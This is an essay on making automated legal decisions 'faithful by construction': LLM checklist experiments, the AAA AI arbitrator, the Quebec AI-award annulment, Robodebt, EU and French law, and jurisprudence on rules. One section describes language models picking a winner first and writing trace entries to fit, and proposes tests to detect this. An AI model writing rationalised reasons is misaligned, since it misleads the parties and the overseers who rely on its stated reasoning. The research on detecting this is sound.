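| Qwen-3 32B | 85% → 75% | 85% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 66% → 24% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 83% → 70% | 45% → 10% | 66% → 56% | 74% → 16% |

Across all 12 models, the second figure averaged about 20 percentage points lower than the first on three of the tasks, and 7 points lower on table queries. These three models followed the edited entries best in chemistry marking, where the total mark is hard to work out without them. Models needed the checklist less in fact-checking, where they averaged 82 per cent accuracy without one. This suggests that a checklist constrains a model least when the model can reach a verdict without it, as it probably can in most routine cases.

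The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is the opposite of what an appeal requires, since an appellant who proves an entry wrong expects the verdict to be reconsidered.

Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the entries as the ultimate truth raised its score after edits from 52 to 63 per cent in chemistry marking but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent in fact-checking. Training the model on examples of following edited entries raised the chemistry score to 73 per cent. In fact-checking, the same training raised the share of decisions that matched the model's own entries from 72 to 93 per cent, so an auditor who only compared forms with decisions would have thought the system much improved. But the score after edits went from 31 to 29 per cent.

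Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass their entries to a program that computed the decision, and the gap between the two figures nearly disappeared in most cases. They attribute much of the original gap to models' difficulty applying the scoring rule, but they think the larger models bypassed the written program steps and worked out the answer directly. Because the program removes both problems, its success does not show how much each contributed. An agency may not need to know, since the remedy is the same for both.

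In that experiment, the model still had to copy its entries into a request to the program, and some small models copied them badly. On chemistry marking, the smallest Gemma model still had a gap of 26 points. An agency can avoid these copying errors by having software read the completed form directly, just as it should have software run a solver instead of trusting a model's report of the result. The published scoring rule is then $h$, the form is $r$, and the customer can add up the score himself.

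### A reader that sees only the trace

For disputes that won't fit on a form, an agency could give the model's written reasoning to a second model, or to the same model in a new run, and have it decide without seeing the case file.

However, the trace must not state the result. If it ends with "so the customer owes the price", the reader only has to copy that sentence, as if a tribunal had given "the claim fails" as its reason. An agency could remove the conclusion, but the rest of the trace might still be so one-sided that the winner is obvious. The trace could also include irrelevant details from the file, such as the customer's surname.

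The reader is also a neural network. If the agency published the reader's weights, the system would meet the definition's two conditions, but the customer could not work out by hand what verdict an edited trace should produce and would have to run the reader again.

A reader might also supply steps that the trace omits. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) asked three models from 2025 or earlier to assess altered versions of 450 correct solutions to mathematical problems. When 70 per cent of the steps were removed from the middle part of a solution, the models still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4. The reference ratings are not an independent standard, because they came from one of the same three models, which had seen the missing steps. But a reader that overlooks such gaps in a legal trace may fill them itself, and the customer would then never see the inference that decided his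 case.

The three models were better at noticing a false step. When they were shown one altered step and the steps before it, they flagged it 83 to 95 per cent of the time, but they also flagged 10 to 30 per cent of correct steps. When they were given the whole solution, they correctly identified the false step only 56 to 68 per cent of the time. A reader with similar weaknesses could know that a trace was faulty without being able to tell the parties which part to argue about.

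A program that scores a checklist avoids these problems, but only by accepting a limited set of entries. It might make sense to use the checklist wherever the legal tests allow it and keep the separate reader for the rest.

### Traces written to reach a result

Even when the file can affect the verdict only through the written trace, a model can still choose a winner first and write the trace to fit, like the judge who picks a winner before ticking her boxes. A model that favours the ice company could write "had not broken off dealings" because the opposite entry would let the customer win. The scoring program would then find for the company, and its verdict would follow faithfully from the entry even though the entry was a rationalisation.

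Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make an argument in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that can serve as a partial reply. A language model produces each fragment of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so they argue that a single pass can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. The model has to write intermediate results and read them back, and with enough written steps it can in theory carry out a computation of any length. On this view, a model that solves a long tax problem could not have computed the answer without first writing the trace.

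This works better for calculations than for verdicts. A model can guess whether a claimant wins without working through the law, because there are only two answers. Some calculations are also short enough to do without the written steps. In the program task, the records had 3 to 15 steps, and the largest Qwen models often gave answers that did not follow from the edited record. A long written search might also be a search for arguments for a winner the model has already chosen.

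A stronger reply is that the record limits what a biased model can do, because to favour the company it would have to make a false entry that someone can check. If the customer kept a copy of the letter ending his dealings with the company, he can show that the entry is false. But the record protects him much less when the entry is "the warning was adequate", because a model could defend either that or its opposite.

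To look for early decisions, Sadhu and colleagues used each model's internal activity to estimate, at each sentence of the trace, which verdict it would give. No model they examined appeared to settle on a verdict before first naming the law. This means little, since most followed the instruction to name the law in their opening sentence. They report that other researchers have found that once a model's answer has stabilised, the text that follows often has little effect on it.

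Even clear evidence of an early decision would not prove rationalisation. A judge may see on the first page that a claim is three years late, decide on that ground and spend the rest of the opinion explaining it. Testing what influences the entries would be more informative. A tester could add an irrelevant remark to the file, such as the earlier reviewer's preference for the supplier, and see whether the model fills in the form differently. If it does, something other than the evidence is affecting the record.

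A tester could also reverse the announced consequences. The tester might first tell the model that a customer who had broken off dealings owes nothing, and then, in a fresh run on the same evidence, that such a customer owes double. The customer's letter is the same in both runs, so the entry should be too. If the entry tends to change so that the same side keeps winning, the model is probably choosing the winner before making the entry. This test would work only if the model relies on the invented rule, and it may instead rely on the real one from its training. Like the intervention test, these tests can expose a problem but cannot prove that there is none, because a model may have biases that no one tested for.

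### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association and its international division have launched an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes between two parties, decided on documents alone. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, both parties must agree to use it, or the case goes to a human arbitrator in the usual way. A case then proceeds as follows:

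1. The system summarises the claims and submissions, and the parties can review and comment on the summary.
2. It assesses the evidence and the merits, applies the law and recommends an outcome.
3. It drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and issues the final award.

The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, a McKinsey company, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. It projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. It reports that trials were 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper, though the projected times imply a 40 to 50 per cent reduction in duration.

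The association says the system uses legal reasoning and that an experienced arbitrator validates each output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. These claims concern the quality of the reasoning. The Mondaq article does not specify whether the recommendation depends only on the written analysis or whether the model writes both with access to the whole file. It also gives no figures for how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome.

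Letting the parties correct the summary is a sensible safeguard, because they can object to a mistake before it affects the award. If the later steps received only the corrected summary, the system would be close to the separate-reader design. But the final award still wouldn't be faithful by construction, because the human arbitrator can depart from the draft for reasons of their own. An arbitrator who signs the draft unchanged may have worked through the case or just found the draft persuasive.

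### An award set aside in Quebec

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. A care provider had claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health body, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider gave notice of the dispute about three years after the contract's 90-day deadline. Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law* reports that the award cited an article nobody could trace, four court decisions that did not exist, and a real but irrelevant decision.

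Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the case, reports that these were the only authorities the arbitrator cited for his legal analysis, apart from those the parties had given him. The court declined to review whether he had interpreted the law correctly. It annulled the award because it concluded that he had probably delegated part of the decision the parties had chosen him to make. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said that citation errors would not always justify annulment. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) adds that the judge, Martin Sheehan, gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

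The false citations are good evidence that AI wrote part of the reasons, but weaker evidence that it chose the result. The arbitrator could have seen that the notice was years late, decided to dismiss the claim, and asked an AI tool to supply the legal argument, as staff attorneys sometimes do for judges. The court answered that a party could reasonably think that checking the decisions might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Checking might have had that effect even if he had reached the result himself, since people may drop a conclusion when they can't find an acceptable argument for it.

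Arbitration bodies have mostly adopted the same principle as the court. According to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*, the American Arbitration Association tells arbitrators in its guidance not to delegate their reasoned judgment to AI. This does not necessarily conflict with its AI arbitrator, because the parties agree to that system in advance and a human signs the award. The parties' consent determines who may decide, but it does not make the stated reasons faithful. A program that scores a checklist could give entirely faithful reasons and still be an improper delegate if the parties had chosen a person to decide.

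Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. The text of an award is unlikely to be enough, because an arbitrator who found and replaced the false citations could have delegated just as much of the decision as one who left them in.

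## What faithful reasons give the losing party

Someone who loses a case wants to know whether the decision was wrong and, if so, how to get it changed. The main argument for systems that are faithful by construction is that they help with both:

1. A losing party can correct a decision only by attacking what produced it.
2. These systems publish what produced the decision.
3. The party, or a lawyer, can read what the system publishes and find any mistakes.
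4. A party who finds a mistake can appeal and have it corrected.

The claim about publication is true by definition if the agency hands over the record and the rules, which Colorado did not do. It doesn't cover how someone arrived at the entries in the record. The other three claims are easier to doubt.

### Justifying a decision and explaining it

On a rival view, published reasons are meant to justify a decision, however the decider reached it. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before proving it, and nobody rejects the proof because of the guess. Similarly, if the law and the evidence show that the ice company's customer owes the money, then he owes it regardless of why the judge ruled against him. American appeal courts partly work this way, since they often uphold a ruling on a ground the trial judge never mentioned.

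This view is right about cases where the law allows just one answer. If a claim is three years late and nobody can extend the deadline, the claimant gains little from learning that the judge also disliked him. The word "only" in the argument is also too strong, because a party can sometimes show that a result is unlawful without knowing how the decider reached it.

The view is less convincing when the law would support either result, as Jerome Frank thought it did for the teacher the school board refused to hire. A sound justification for refusing one applicant doesn't explain why the agency accepted another with the same record. If the agency chose between them by surname, the refusal was unlawful, even though an honest official could have refused for the stated reason.

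The losing party also has a practical problem when the stated reason did not produce the decision, because refuting that reason may not change the outcome. A judge who distrusts a witness's manner but writes that the testimony was inconsistent can give another reason if an appeal court rejects that one and sends the case back. If a published rule instead computes the verdict from the record, and correcting an entry changes the rule's result, the verdict must change too.

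Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have generally judged an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers thought of later. But this does not ensure that the stated grounds were the real ones.

The argument would still hold with the weaker premise that a decision is easier to correct when people know what produced it than when they know only how the decider defends it.

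### Do readers find the mistakes?

People who can read a rule may still not notice when it gives a bad answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, two saw only its predictions, and one had no model. The formula used either two or eight features of an apartment. All four groups with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. The last two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

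People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the two bad predictions. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

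This is weak evidence about losing parties, who know the facts of their own case, may have a lawyer, and have much more reason to look closely than someone paid $2.50 to price apartments. The experiments are probably better evidence about officials who check a program's decisions before the agency sends them out. An agency could ask these officials to write down their own answer before seeing the program's, and it could flag unusual combinations of facts.

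*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people's reactions to flawed chains of reasoning from language models. Their trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, and higher agreement and trust went with finding fewer errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that losing parties may be better at finding errors, because they usually disagree with the verdict. An official who expected the program's result may be worse at noticing that the result depends on a mistake.

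The participants found omissions the hardest errors to detect. This matters for legal derivations because a derivation shows the rules the program applied but not an exception that nobody encoded. The ice customer's lawyer might notice the missing exception, but the customer probably won't unless he compares the program's rules with the law.

Neither study gave a legal derivation to someone who had lost a case. Researchers could adapt the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which assigned each participant to one of five conditions, including one that showed the model's reasoning trace and one that showed a summary of it. Each participant worked through eight problems, four of which the AI system had answered wrongly. Someone who trusted every answer would be wrong half the time, so researchers can tell explanations that help people find errors from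 those that only increase trust. A tribunal could run the same kind of test on past decisions, with errors planted in half of them.

### Care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care, including help with dressing and bathing, for people with severe physical disabilities. Those hours had previously depended on nurses' assessments. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the algorithm cut the hours of many of the 8,800 people in the program. Recipients who sued alleged that the average cut was 43 per cent.

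People already in the program could tell something was wrong without understanding the formula, because they could compare their new hours with their old ones. Someone new to the program had no earlier figure to compare and might have accepted too few hours without knowing it.

In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court held that the trial court had properly found that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. None of these holdings required the court to find a mistake in the scoring.

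The trial judge Wendell Griffen's main ruling, in May 2018, concerned procedure. Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the department gave the public inadequate notice before it started using the algorithm. Griffen ruled in their favour and barred the department from using the algorithm to allocate hours until the department adopted rules in the way state law requires.

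The plaintiffs therefore won without showing which part of the formula had reduced their hours. This is a counterexample to the claim that a party can succeed only by attacking what produced the decision. But the ruling did not change the formula's content, and three days later a legislative subcommittee approved an emergency rule that would let the department use the algorithm again. The trial court held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019 because the emergency rule did not violate the express terms of Griffen's order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In dissent, Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have circumvented the order.

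The department also appealed the permanent injunction. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Womack, 2019), the court dismissed that appeal as moot because the department had by then adopted a new rule and the trial court had lifted the injunction.

Faithful reasons would have helped the recipients challenge the formula itself by showing them the answers the department had recorded about them, the score those answers produced and the rule that turned the score into hours. A woman whose hours fell from 40 to 24 could have checked whether the assessor had wrongly recorded that she could dress herself. If the entries were right, she could have argued that the rule gave too few hours to someone in her condition.

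Unlike reasons given after a decision, public notice lets people object to a rule before it is applied. Arkansas recipients needed both notice and individual reasons, since it is hard to comment usefully on a scoring rule without examples of how it affects people.

### A faithful reason for an unlawful debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

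Here is an example with invented benefit rates. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman works for half the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight. For the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and correctly claims $600 each time. She owes nothing, but an averaging program would calculate:

```
Income for the year:                       $26,000
Average income per fortnight:              $1,000
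Benefit due at that income:                $200
Benefit paid:                              $600
Overpayment per fortnight:                 $400
Debt for 13 fortnights:                    $5,200
```

If the department published this calculation and the rules behind it, its reasons would be faithful by construction and would pass the intervention test. If a tester halved her income for the year, the average would fall to $500, the benefit due would rise to $450 and the debt would fall to $1,950, as the rules imply.

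The debt would still be unlawful even if the reason given for it were faithful. A *lawful* reason is one that the law allows an authority to use and that rests on the evidence the law requires. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the law on calculating income. To establish an overpayment, the department needed to know what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. The Commission thought it unsound to assume that averaging alone could prove a debt.

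According to passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, internal legal advice seems to have assumed that anyone with a debt from averaging had failed to report a change in income. The department needed evidence of such a failure before it could charge a penalty, and the Commission called the assumption "extraordinary".

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. As LSJ explains, recipients in effect had to prove they did not owe the money, when the department should have had to prove they did. The Imperial College team faced a similar choice about abandoned babies, where how the program handled missing facts determined who lost.

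Publishing the calculation would still have helped. The woman in the example could notice, without knowing any law, that the department had credited her with $1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing. She could then look for payslips, or ask a lawyer whether the department was allowed to use an average.

Averaging was not secret. LSJ reports that the department had used it before Robodebt, though relatively seldom and usually by agreement. During the scheme, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous appeals. The tribunal therefore understood the method well enough to rule on it, but its rulings do not show that most of the 400,000 people knew how the department had calculated their debts.

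Those rulings are the strongest evidence against the claim that finding a mistake leads to its correction. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite the tribunal's decisions and several inquiries. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the department went on averaging other people's income. In 2020, the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA (2024).

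An agency that stores its records and derivations could respond to a lost appeal much more quickly by finding every decision that used the rejected rule, correcting the rule and rerunning those cases. The design makes this easy, but a court or legislature may still have to force an agency that does not want to lose the money.

### French law and rules that revise themselves

The French Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) comes fairly close to requiring a system of this kind for some official decisions. The Council was reviewing a law that let public bodies base decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. The senators who challenged the law argued that officials would give up their duty to assess each person's situation. They also worried that if an algorithm could learn and revise its own rules, an administration might not know which rules had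 produced a decision.

The Council upheld the law because it found enough safeguards:

- The administration must define the rules and criteria in advance, and may apply only the law in force.
- The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
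- The person can appeal to the administration, which may not then rely exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The Council added that the administration must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval therefore cannot be the only basis for a decision. A program that decides by precedent could probably comply if an official approved each new precedent before the program used it.

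These conditions overlap with the definition of "faithful by construction", since they require rules fixed in advance and an account of how those rules applied. But the Council's decision does not require that the case file affect the verdict only through a record the person can dispute. A neural network with fixed weights does not revise its own rules, so the ban on self-revising algorithms does not apply to it. The duty to explain its decisions in detail is a bigger obstacle, unless courts accept a post-hoc explanation. A separate French law requires administrations, under certain conditions, to publish the rules of their main decision-making algorithms online, according to the Assemblée nationale.

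The other safeguards also limit where an agency could use these designs. The rule on health data would have prevented a French agency from using an algorithm alone to set care hours like Arkansas's, or to decide the supplement for a disabled child in the earlier benefit example. The appeal rule brings in an official's judgment, whose actual grounds may again be hidden. This may still be better for the person appealing, since the official can notice an unlawful rule that the program would apply again.

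### The procedure "actually applied"

In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes her credit score as good, while Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, write that Dun & Bradstreet's evaluation put her score too low. If both are right, a different score counted against her, and an explanation of the good one would have been useless to her.

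The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to a woman identified as CK, and a court dismissed the company's challenge in October 2019. The city of Vienna then refused to enforce the decision, so CK returned to court, and that court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. A system that prints its reasons with each refusal would spare people in her position most of this litigation.

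The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. In effect, the explanation must be faithful, so a convincing account of some other procedure would not be enough, even if it fitted the result.

The Court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so an agency that published its entire record and rule base would still have to add a summary, which someone could check against the full derivation.

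The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. A system with published rules can compute this exactly by changing an entry in the record and rerunning the rules. But a company can do the same with an opaque model, so the judgment does not require the verdict to come from published reasons.

Such information can also be unhelpful if it covers only one change at a time. The earlier credit model adds 50 points for high debts or missed payments (or both) and 40 for a short time in the current job. If the lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more, an applicant with all three problems would still score 90 without the debts and 50 with a longer time in her job, so neither change alone would get her the loan. She would get it only if she had neither high debts nor missed payments, so a useful explanation would have to mention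 both.

The EU judgment treats secrets differently from the French decision. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's right to know. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, but the authority or court may withhold some details from the person in a given case. An applicant without those details would depend on someone else to find any mistake.

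## What a fixed procedure loses in flexibility and legal judgment

Robodebt applied an unlawful rule, but a lawful rule can also give a bad result. A judge who notices a bad result can sometimes find a way to avoid it. A system that computes every verdict from a published rule has no obvious way to do so.

### Open texture, discretion and equity

In 1958, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal terms have this *open texture* because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in all of them. The people who banned vehicles to keep the park peaceful had not decided how much peace they would give up for a child's electric car.

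*Discretion* is authority to choose between outcomes that the law permits. A by-law might let the park keeper issue permits as he thinks fit. Hart believed that judges also exercise discretion when open texture leaves the law unsettled.

*Equity*, in Aristotle's sense, corrects a rule that gives a clear but unjust answer because its author had to write in general terms. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and an ambulance driver enters to reach a man with a heart attack. An ambulance is a vehicle on any reading, so a judge who refuses to fine the driver is correcting the rule, not interpreting the word "vehicle".

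Open texture, discretion and equity affect a program at different points. Open texture is a problem for whoever enters "vehicle: yes" in the record. Discretion usually becomes an entry reporting what an official chose, as in the Nationality Act program. Equity matters when the record is accurate and the program has applied the rule correctly, but the result is still wrong.

### The argument against fixed procedures

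The usual objection to deciding cases by a fixed procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Good adjudication sometimes departs from what the stated rules yield.
2. Some of the cases that call for a departure are ones nobody foresaw.
3. A procedure fixed in advance cannot make a departure nobody foresaw.
4. So a fixed procedure will decide some cases badly.

The ambulance supports the first premise but not the second, because a careful drafter would think of ambulances and list them. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller gave a better example, in which some local people want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Few drafters would have made an exception for that.

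The third premise is too strong. A program could contain the rule "admit the vehicle if excluding it would be absurd", which would admit the truck even though nobody had foreseen it. But a person would have to enter "absurd: yes" in the record, and that entry would settle the case. The reasons would be faithful by construction but almost empty, like those of the tribunal that records "the claim fails". A designer can keep as much flexibility as she likes by using vague entries, but the vaguer the entries, the less the losing party learns from them. The premise is more plausible if limited to procedures whose entries are specific enough to dispute.

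### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

In 1882, in New York State, 16-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather Francis. Francis's will left small sums to his two daughters and nearly everything else to Elmer, but Francis had recently remarried and had talked of changing it. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting. The case, *Riggs v. Palmer*, reached the state's highest court in 1889.

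The statute on wills did not mention murder. Simplified, a program that encoded it would contain this rule:

```
An heir receives what the will leaves him if
    the will is valid, and
    nobody has revoked it, and
    the person who made it is dead.
```

All three conditions are met, so the program would give Elmer the property. The poisoning would not affect the result, because the program's vocabulary has no term for how the grandfather died.

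The court decided against Elmer. The majority thought the legislature could not have intended a murderer to inherit from his victim, and relied on the old principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented and would have let him inherit, as the program would have. They argued that the legislature had specified exactly how a will can be revoked, and that taking the inheritance away added a punishment the criminal law did not provide for.

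Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, used the case in 1967 to argue that principles like the majority's are already part of the law. If he is right, the court departed from the stated rule but not from the law, which still supports the first premise. The obvious repair is to encode the principle along with the statute, but Dworkin warned that principles do not work like rules. Someone who trespasses on a path for long enough can acquire a right to use it, so the law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong. A program that applied the principle as a strict rule would get those cases wrong.

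Many American states have since passed statutes that stop killers from inheriting, and a program that encoded one of these would decide *Riggs* as the court did. But the new rule can also produce a wrong result, for example by disinheriting someone who helped a dying spouse to commit suicide. In the United Kingdom, the Forfeiture Act 1982 gives judges discretion to relax the bar for killings other than murder, instead of listing every deserving case.

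### Adding exceptions

Defeasible rules, such as those in Catala, are the simplest way to make a program more flexible. A programmer can add "unless the heir murdered the person who made the will" without rewriting the rest. However, the program applies only the exceptions that someone has written down.

Designers can look for missing exceptions before a real case exposes them. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a method that compares the decisions produced by several encodings of the same provision, selects borderline cases on which they disagree, and turns these into concrete stories. The researchers tried it on nine encodings, all written by language models, of ten provisions of EU law. Some of the disagreements matched real controversies in legal commentaries. Differences in the encodings' structure did not predict how much their decisions would differ, so comparing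 structure alone would not have been enough.

The method can reveal a gap only if the encodings treat it differently. The models in the trial received only the text of each provision, without the commentaries or related law that a legal expert would consult. If nine models received only the New York statute on wills, all nine encodings might give Elmer the property, and comparing them would not reveal the gap.

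### Encoding what the rules are for

A program might handle new cases better if it represented the purpose of its rules. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued in 1993 that programs like HYPO did not represent purposes, and so compared cases without showing why the similarities mattered. Their examples were old disputes about wild animals. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed the idea into a method that links each factor to a value promoted by deciding for the side that factor favours. The program then uses precedents to infer which values outrank others.

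In *Pierson v. Post*, Post was hunting a fox for sport when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson won because Post had not yet caught the fox, and a requirement of capture gives people a clear rule. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, Keeble made his living by trapping ducks on his own pond, and won against a neighbour who had scared them away with gunfire. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman had almost closed his net around a shoal when a rival slipped in and took the fish, and the rival won. A simplified version of the analysis looks like this, with an invented fourth case:

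| Case | A win for the pursuer promotes | A win for the other side promotes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | | clear rules | other side |
| *Keeble* | livelihoods, property | clear rules | pursuer |
| *Young* | livelihoods | clear rules, livelihoods | other side |
| New: a landowner hunts for sport on her own land | property | clear rules | |

The values explain *Young*. Both men were earning a living, so livelihood favoured neither, and the need for clear rules decided the case. *Keeble* shows that livelihood and property together outrank clear rules, but it does not show whether property alone does. The new case therefore remains undecided until someone adds a ranking of property against clear rules.

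This approach can decide combinations of facts that no court has seen, as long as the precedents establish a ranking of the values involved. But somebody still has to foresee that a type of fact might matter. The approach would not have helped in *Riggs* unless the program had a factor for killing the person who made the will.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude* that a working program also needs more than a ranking. They rebuilt CATO's analysis of trade secrets so that nine of its 26 factors can be present to some degree between 0 and 1. They needed thresholds to decide when a degree is high enough, and weights to balance competing values. Seven of the program's 37 conclusions depend on thresholds, and only one requires balancing values.

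The program weighs competing factors only when deciding whether the defendant used improper means. It compares how questionable the defendant's methods were with how easily the defendant could have obtained the information legitimately. Suppose the methods score 1, legitimate access scores 0.6, and the program multiplies each score by a weight. With both weights at 1, the plaintiff is ahead 1 to 0.6, but doubling the weight on legitimate access puts the defendant ahead 1.2 to 1.

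Bench-Capon and Atkinson take their weights and thresholds from precedents, but they acknowledge that courts only rank such things, without assigning them numbers. Many different weights would fit the same few decisions and then give different results in the next case. If the agency publishes its weights, the losing party can ask why one is 2 and not 1, but will find no answer in the program, because no published rule computes the weights.

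A judge might not have a good answer either. Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Courtney Cox's argument that the debate about a right to a human decision has overlooked how often judges are unsure what they ought to do. An exact weight can hide that uncertainty, because the program gives a definite verdict even when the person who chose the weight was guessing.

### Leaving the hard cases to someone else

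A system could decline hard cases, as Gardner's program did with contested questions about contracts. Someone else then has to decide those cases, and the design does not guarantee anything about that person's reasons.

The system also has to recognise which cases are hard. A program like Gardner's would probably have classified *Riggs* as easy, because the will was valid and the grandfather was dead. Equity is often needed in cases like this, where the rule gives a clear answer. But if barristers can contest nearly every word of a statute, as Leith argues, a program that declined every contestable question would hardly decide anything.

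### Letting an official overrule the program

An agency could let an official review every verdict and overrule the bad ones, so it would not have to identify hard cases in advance. This restores judgment, but the stated reasons may no longer be what decided the case.

If she reads the whole file and can change any result, even the verdicts she doesn't overrule stand partly because she let them. She might have spared a polite claimant from a harsh rule but not a rude one. Both would receive a derivation that correctly follows from the record, but the rude claimant's would omit part of the reason he lost. The final verdict depends on the file through the official as well as through the record, so the system fails the definition's second condition.

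A 2016 experiment on American federal judges by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn suggests that the worry is realistic. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the conviction. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's personal characteristics. The experiment involved only a few dozen judges and one case, and the precedent was fairly weak, so judges may well follow stronger ones.

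An agency could limit the damage by letting the official change only the published rules and then rerunning the program. In *Riggs*, she would have to publish an exception for heirs who murder. She might still write it because she wanted Elmer to lose, but it would also apply to later heirs, including a murderer she pitied. The drawback is that Elmer would lose under a rule that did not exist when he acted, which is close to what the dissenting judges complained about.

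Another option is to allow overrides only in the individual's favour, so that an official could cancel a debt to the state but not create one. This works when the state is the other party, but it would not work in a dispute between individuals such as *Riggs*, where any help for the daughters was a loss to Elmer.

### Schauer's defence of rules that fit badly

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepted that rules decide some cases badly, but he did not think this was a decisive reason against following them. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he treats a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose imperfectly. A restaurant might ban dogs because they disturb the customers. The ban excludes a quiet dog that would disturb nobody and admits other nuisances. But if the staff set the ban aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose, they are applying only the purpose, and the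 rule makes no difference.

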